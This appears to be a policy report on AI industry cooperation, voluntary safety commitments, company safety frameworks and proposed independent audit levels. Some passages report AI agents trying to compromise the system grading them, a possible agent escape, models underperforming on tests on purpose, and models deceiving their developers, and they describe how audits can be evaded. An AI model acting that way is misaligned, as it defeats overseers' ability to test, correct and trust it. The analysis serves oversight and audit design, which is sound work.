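The most specific proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, announced in July. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security. A Google vice president praised the bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

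Under the bill, companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Companies that received information would need internal controls to keep staff from using it for anything else. The exemption for sharing information wouldn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase AI risk overall, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead.

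The safeguards on slowdowns are weaker. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period between the notice and the slowdown. The notice would also stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn about an agreement that affected them.

The Defense Production Act shows what stronger safeguards could look like. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements that the president initiates for national defense. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would reasonably work, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement and report on its effects to Congress each year. The Trump administration has used the act for munitions and nuclear energy. The act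 is an unlikely route to an AI slowdown for now, since the president has called fears about AI "a hoax".

The Schiff–Banks bill faces obstacles of its own. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Senate still hadn't begun debating its version of the defense bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The delay also threatens the 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

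### Does cooperation protect the leading companies?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the leading companies could use safety to keep competitors out. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether this could happen, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. An expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

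The objection applies most directly to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. In September the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House plan for it stalled.

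The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news article, the organizers didn't expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first. Those developers would avoid the cost, but they might later have to follow standards they didn't help write. Some in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry.

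ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta has a commercial interest in avoiding rules written by companies that are ahead of it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial interests too, and neither side's interests make its concerns unfounded.

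Europe's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible for faults that drive customers away, but much less so for rare disasters or harm to people who aren't customers.

The objection that cooperation protects incumbents is stronger for some joint activities than for others. Sharing warnings does little to protect incumbents, and a small developer would benefit from receiving them for free. It is therefore hard to defend the Forum's policy of sharing warnings only with members, except when a warning is too dangerous to share more widely. Common standards are a more serious concern, because a test that costs Google very little could be too expensive for a startup. Organizers could reduce the problem by requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models and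 by giving smaller developers a vote.

An agreement to slow down would protect the leading companies if it kept every company in its current position, and it would harm customers whatever its terms. This kind of agreement needs the strictest safeguards: limits tying it to a specific danger, a fixed end date, approval by someone other than the companies, and publication of the terms. Publication may be the most useful safeguard, because competitors harmed by the agreement have the strongest reason to examine it.

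### Secrets, security and trust

Companies would still withhold some information even if the law were perfectly clear. Safety methods can be valuable trade secrets when they also improve the product, as the 2017 research by OpenAI and DeepMind did. Describing a failure usually reveals less than explaining how to fix it, so companies can share warnings more easily than solutions, though a struggling competitor may need the solutions most.

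Security also limits how widely companies can share information. Companies can use a shared jailbreak to repair their safeguards, but a criminal could exploit it if it leaked. The Forum has built a secure system for its members, and cybersecurity companies have exchanged this kind of information for years, so the problem seems manageable for small groups.

Trust is harder to build, because a company can't easily tell whether its rivals are sharing as much as it is. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they think sharing could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also doesn't want voluntary exchanges to trigger a legal duty to report. That is reasonable for a minor anomaly, but it wouldn't justify hiding a serious breach from regulators.

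The nuclear industry overcame similar problems after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how power companies set up a private regulator that evaluates their plants and shares the results within the industry. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, an example of what Askell and colleagues call Shared Downside. But most of those companies weren't competing for the same customers, so they had less to lose by being candid than AI developers do.

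### The United States and China

Cooperation between American and Chinese developers is much more limited. Baidu, a Chinese search company, joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 but left in 2020. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and its members' joint work on distillation is partly aimed at Chinese developers. An American developer would find it awkward to exchange warnings with a company it accuses of copying its models.

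Proposed American laws would reinforce the division. A draft House bill from June 2026 would promote AI standards with like-minded governments and expressly exclude China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An October bill on protecting AI models and critical infrastructure would bar companies headquartered in China from joint work with industry under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports. Excluding China makes sense for information about how to steal or copy a model, but less sense for lessons about preventing accidents, because an agent that escapes from a test in China could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones.

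American testers such as METR can download and examine many Chinese models without any agreement, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models. Neither side can see models that the other keeps internal.

Other governments are trying to start broader cooperation. In September 2026, 21 countries called for independent testing of frontier models and shared reporting of serious incidents, and nine more soon joined them. The United States and China did not sign. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which interested countries would share reports of failures and near misses, as airlines do, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

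A pilot without the two leading AI powers would miss most frontier development, but its participants could still work out what a useful incident report contains and how to keep it secure. Either country could join later without much trust in the other. For example, a report that a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet would help another developer avoid the same mistake but would barely help it build a more powerful model.

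## What safety norms have companies accepted?

The leading AI companies have also made joint promises about how each will behave. The three main sets, all voluntary, are the commitments they gave the Biden White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Most of the detail is in the safety frameworks that individual companies have written.

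### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or making copies of themselves. They also promised to share information with other organizations about safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The center, a non-profit, strongly supported the commitments. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that the commitments covered only future models more capable than those already available.

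Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as steps to take while the government worked on regulation. President Biden later issued an executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

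Companies made the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, 16 companies signed, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models.

The Seoul commitments have three parts, which the Future of Life Institute quotes in its index. First, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if precautions can't keep the risk below it, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Second, the company gives particular people responsibility for safety and enough resources to do the job. Third, it tells the public how it is carrying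 out the other commitments, though it may withhold some sensitive commercial information.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the strongest in any of the three sets, but each company chooses its own threshold. The third part is also loose, because companies only have to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders do.

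By June 2026 two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still hadn't published a framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed a separate set of commitments written by a research institute under China's industry ministry. These call on companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines", appoint someone to lead on AI safety, and assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

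### How a safety framework works

In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI applied the highest level of concern in its Preparedness Framework for the first time. It did so for the model Astra because of the risk that it could carry out cyberattacks.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tracks risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes two levels of capability for each risk. A model at the High level would make existing dangers worse, while one at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

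Next, OpenAI tests the model. Automated tests quickly indicate how capable it is, and slower "deep dives", such as experts trying to elicit dangerous behavior, check the results. In early August, OpenAI said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, says that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

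Each level requires certain safeguards, and a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI began tightening security before it reached a final conclusion about Astra. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted the files that contain the model, and added monitoring. It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

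OpenAI was right to act before it was certain. Tests of frontier models often give unclear results, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a company that waits for proof could use a dangerous model for months without the right protection.

Finally, a company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees from different parts of the company, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee can reverse their decision.

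This process depends heavily on judgment. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between most of OpenAI's thresholds and particular test scores, so two careful groups could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model is Critical. The people who make the decision are all OpenAI employees or board members. Even so, the company sometimes holds a model back. In late September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version, because of safety concerns.

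OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes precautions at three stages: sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal deployment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

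### How the frameworks differ

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published frameworks by June 2026. The table below shows the grade the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave each one and the main differences. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

| Developer | Grade | Thresholds | Internal deployment | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Mostly descriptions, with some numbers for automated research | Risk reports cover it, but the process for some uses is unfinished | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
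| OpenAI | C+ | Mostly descriptions, with a more numerical one for AI research | Safeguards apply during development at the Critical level | Executives, though a board committee can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind | C | Descriptions | Covered for automated research and misalignment, but not for misuse | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | C- | Benchmark scores for some cyber risks, nothing specific for chemical and biological weapons | Part of the plan that Meta assesses for each model | Chief AI Officer |
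| xAI | D | Numbers for biological and chemical weapons and loss of control | xAI intends to publish information about its internal use | Nobody named |

The institute wants companies to make their thresholds measurable, so that outsiders can tell when a model has crossed one. xAI has some of the clearest numerical thresholds but received the lowest grade of the five companies. Reviewers found that its framework doesn't connect a bad score to any particular safeguard or decision. The framework even allows xAI to release a model when the benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified.

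Google DeepMind, by contrast, matches each of its critical thresholds to a level of security on a scale developed by RAND, but it doesn't define the thresholds with numbers. Models that could greatly help someone make weapons need a lower level of security than models that could automate AI research. Outsiders can therefore see what is supposed to happen when a model crosses a threshold, but not exactly when it has crossed one. A good framework needs both numerical thresholds and a set response to crossing them. Companies would have to keep revising the numbers as models outgrow the tests.

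The companies don't agree on what counts as a catastrophe either. Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definition in California law. xAI sets its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under both definitions but would fall below OpenAI's casualty threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns even larger disasters, such as threats to human existence.

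Anthropic's policy also lists the precautions the company will take itself and, separately, the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic is being honest about what it thinks it can manage alone, but this approach means a company can follow its own framework perfectly and still do less than it considers necessary.

Whether anyone can overrule OpenAI's leaders matters more than the institute's objection to those leaders overruling the Safety Advisory Group, because executives overrule their advisers in most companies. OpenAI's board committee can overrule the leaders. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse a risk report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, but it is unclear whether they can veto other decisions. Meta's board oversees the process but has no stated power over releases. Google DeepMind names no board committee for the task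 in its framework, and xAI names no oversight body in its own.

### The White House accord

The third set of promises followed the summer's testing incidents and a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier sets, did not sign, nor did any European or Chinese developer.

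The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
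2. An internal team to make sure the controls are working and the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to make sure the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine points out that the wording about hacking came after several signatories had disclosed such incidents. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and agreed that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

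The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, but it does more to bring in outside reviewers. When the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks in June, those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described no internal or external audits. The accord would therefore change most at these three companies. Anthropic had already promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, and OpenAI's framework called for independent audits of its security.

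The original text gave no dates. On December 3, company representatives met the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published the deadlines below, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
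|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), commits the companies to everything in the table except the board meeting, which they "will aim" to hold. These dates make the accord easier to check, because it is easier to tell whether a company has an auditor by the new year than whether its controls are "robust".

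The order of the deadlines is less reassuring, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. The standards are internal, so the six companies could end up with six different sets. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### What the accord leaves undefined

The largest gap is the lack of a standard for auditors to apply. The accord doesn't specify what they must test or name them, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government won't appoint a common auditor and that there will be no single method of testing. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have met their commitments. The companies' regular meetings could eventually produce a shared standard.

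The board committee receives the auditor's findings, but no one has to publish them, and the accord doesn't say who outside the company may read them. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The agency would then learn about a serious problem even if the board preferred to keep it quiet. Confidential reports to the government would also protect trade secrets better than full publication.

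The accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, it was given no role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It has since helped set the deadlines, a form of supervision but not enforcement. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, by about the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

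Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, according to Aalok Mehta in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Mehta, who used to lead Google's policy on responsible AI, is at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. The December deadlines probably make such a case easier to bring, since it's hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, such as having robust controls.

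The accord also leaves out the limits on speed that Amodei proposed less than three weeks earlier. In Gan's model, audits do little to slow the race without such limits.

### The norms compared

The next table lists the main norms, including a US government review of new models before release, which Trump created by executive order on June 2, 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes that review as voluntary. In the table, "No joint promise" means that none of the three sets of commitments expressly covers the norm.

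| Norm | What companies have promised | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | To test future frontier models (2023) | The developer and any testers it invites | No set penalty |
| Publishing a safety framework | To set thresholds and explain how they measure risk (Seoul) | Anyone who reads it | Criticism and poor grades |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Not to develop or deploy it if they can't control the risk (Seoul) | The developer | No set penalty |
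| Monitoring models | To have internal controls and a team that checks them (accord) | The team, the auditor and a board committee | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
| Outside audit | To hire an auditor by the end of 2026 (accord) | The board committee | No set penalty |
| Government review before release | No joint promise | Federal officials, if the developer takes part | The developer can decline |
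| Testing before internal use | No joint promise | The developer, under its own framework | Depends on the framework |
| Incident disclosure | No joint promise to tell the public, though the 2023 signatories agreed to share information about risks | Mostly the developer | Depends on whether a law requires a report |
| Protection of staff who speak up | No joint promise | The company, and authorities where a law applies | Legal protection in some places |

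Of the joint promises, the accord's first layer comes closest to covering internal use, since it requires monitoring during training as well as deployment. But monitoring can begin after employees have started using a model, and by then the model may already have done damage. A promise to test models before internal use would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although the test might not have revealed the danger.

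The accord also doesn't require companies to report incidents to anyone but their own boards. A board can order repairs, but it doesn't have to warn other developers about similar faults. This omission is strange because the agreement was partly a response to the summer's incidents.

Laws and the companies' own policies give employees more protection than the joint promises do. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June. Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. California law protects certain employees who tell authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's AI law. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. A European code of practice for complying with the EU's AI law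 says companies should not retaliate against staff who raise concerns.

### Is a vague promise better than none?

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This shared commitment is the best argument for the accord. Customers and investors, who had no common list of what to expect from these companies before September, can now ask each one to name its auditor and board committee members.

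His support also suggests that the accord demands little. It opens by saying that every company is responsible for its own technology, which is almost the same principle he has used to reject industry-wide coordination.

Supporters can also point to its speed, since the first deadlines fall three months after signing, much sooner than legislation usually takes effect. The National Law Review adds that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together, though those regulators can also impose penalties.

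Mehta thinks companies have good reasons to keep their promises without being forced to. They want customers to trust AI when polls show wide skepticism, and many of their employees worry about dangers they have seen in unreleased models. Both reasons are real, but customers may never learn about a problem with an internal model, and worried employees can't do much if executives disagree with them.

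Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects some of the harshest reactions to the pledge. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, pointed out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer any way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus summarized it as "We agree not to be regulated", followed by a request for trust.

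Connor Martin makes a more detailed criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He used to help run the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The law requires the terms of that committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord says the signatories "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had violated a term worded that way. The signatories use the firmer word "will" when they promise to keep meeting one another, which Martin suggests could be read as a signal that federal antitrust enforcers would tolerate such meetings.

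Martin wrote before the December deadlines, which replaced some of the loose wording with actions that outsiders could verify. The deadlines don't address his other objection, that moving resources to safety makes business sense for a company only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making models more capable. The accord doesn't directly change either return. It could do so indirectly if customers began to avoid companies with bad audits, but they would need to see the results first.

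David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. His argument has some support, since on the day of the signing a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. A lawsuit may be an adequate response to a break-in at one company, but it would do little good after the kind of catastrophe the frameworks are meant to prevent.

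## What would an independent audit examine?

The White House accord calls for each company to hire an outside auditor but doesn't settle what the auditor should examine. Brundage and colleagues had already proposed in January 2026 that auditors check a company's claims about safety and security. Because a company could pass that check easily by claiming very little, the auditors would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

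Brundage also runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for these audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and it could gain business if audits spread.

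### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. The table shows how far existing policies and rules deal with each.

| Risk | Example | Companies' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behavior | An AI agent permanently deletes important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
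| Poor information security | A spy steals a model | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Harm from people's relationship with AI | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | No | Partly |

The list leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared the list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is good evidence that the list covers past harms, but it can't show whether the list would cover an unprecedented disaster.

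### The company as a whole

An accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company that made it. The company may have riskier models that the auditor never sees, or it may add a tool or relax a filter after the tests. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's files carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

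Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors would test versions of a model without the usual safeguards to see what it could do if those safeguards failed. They would also read training documents and the company's own test results.

Auditors could compare a company's records of computing use with its account of its work. A large gap could mean that the company has lost track of its own activities or is hiding a training run. Auditors would read board minutes, release checklists, incident reports and approval emails to see how the company made its decisions. They would then interview staff to learn whether people follow the written procedures, and might sit in on meetings.

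METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a step in this direction, because it assessed four companies instead of particular models and wasn't tied to product launches. But the companies supplied the information and approved what METR could disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much checking an audit involves. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for its conclusion, which could be that the company is dangerous. The table below gives the researchers' very uncertain cost estimates and, in the last column, their view in January 2026.

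| Level | Length of the work | Cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

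At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system, mainly by sending it questions and tasks. The auditor can test several versions, read the model's reasoning and switch off some filters. The company also provides an organization chart, interviews with key staff and signed statements about how it trained the model. The auditor takes most of this on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and would probably miss anything the company chose to hide.

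At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads samples of the training logs and decision records, and interviews staff from several departments. It also looks for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests and compares statistical patterns to confirm that the model it received is the one in use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting and rules that nobody follows. The auditor could conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. It still has to assume that its samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

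At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything the company does. The lead auditor stays for years, can interview anyone relevant, sees the models' internal workings and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Automatic monitoring tracks training and deployment. The auditor could then report that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on working monitoring equipment and at least one honest and competent auditor.

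AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

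The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that in the past year had built a system no more than three months behind the best. The paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, so it recommended research and trials for both.

Later events make AAL-2 look less adequate for the leading companies than it did in January. Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. By July, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to compromise the system grading them. An honest company can pass on false information if its models have deceived it, and an AAL-2 auditor has only limited ways to detect this.

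### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before internal use. It says the tests ran from March 1 to March 10 and employees began using the model on March 15. The auditor first has to settle what "internal use" means, because a few researchers may have tried an early version weeks before the rest of the staff.

At AAL-1, the auditor would see a test report with those dates and a signed statement that the report is accurate. It could run similar tests and get similar scores. That would make the company's claim to have tested the model believable, but the auditor would have to rely almost entirely on the company's word for the dates.

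An AAL-2 auditor could compare the test logs with the computing records and the release checklist, and ask engineers when they first used the model. The auditor might find that one team had been using an early version since February 20, which would make the claim false or at least misleading. If the records and interviews agreed, the auditor could say that the company had followed its procedure for this model, but couldn't say the same of models outside the sample.

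With AAL-3 access, the auditor would be watching in March, so it wouldn't have to reconstruct the dates afterwards. It could extend the conclusion to every major model in the company, as long as the monitoring worked. At AAL-4, it could also look for a copy running on computers the company had kept out of the monitoring system.

The claim could be true at every level and still offer little protection. The tests might have been too easy, or the company might have tested the model in isolation and then given it access to the internet and internal code. An auditor who only checks the date would miss both problems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and standards of success instead of just confirming that the company applied its own.

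For this claim, the biggest gain is in moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where the auditor checks records instead of relying on the company's account. This costs an extra few hundred thousand dollars or somewhat more, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

### Who should pay the auditor?

A company that hires its own auditor can decline to hire it again. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid the firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing a lot of money if it objected to Enron's accounts, and its consulting work could have led it to audit things it had helped design.

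The United States responded with a law that restricted such conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for inattention to detail and for following procedures so mechanically that they could miss serious problems. Clients still pay their auditors, so part of the original conflict remains.

The conflict could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other work.

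Pressure can also come from working closely with a company. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from managers. Outside evaluators who spend months inside an AI company are more independent than those employees were, but they may find it awkward to criticize people they work beside.

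The proposed remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

- **Accreditation** would require auditors to show that they understand AI, auditing methods and ethics, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without it could still help with narrow technical tasks.
- **Cooling-off periods** would make people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Long waits would exclude many of the few experts available, so recent employees might instead work as subcontractors with a limited role. Lead auditors could hold no shares directly in the company.
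- **Other ways of paying** include fees from insurers or large customers, a levy on the industry, and a fund run by a regulator.
- **An auditor of auditors** would set standards, inspect audits and punish bad ones. It could give a second team the same access and see whether that team reached the same conclusion.

Insurers pay for some of the damage, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But some are already excluding AI from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to care about harm it doesn't cover. An industry levy looks more promising, especially if the body that collects the money also assigns the auditors. Otherwise, a company could still choose a lenient auditor and have someone else pay. METR takes no fees from developers but still depends on their permission, so changing who pays is only a partial solution.

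Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying for audits, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and their AAL-3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

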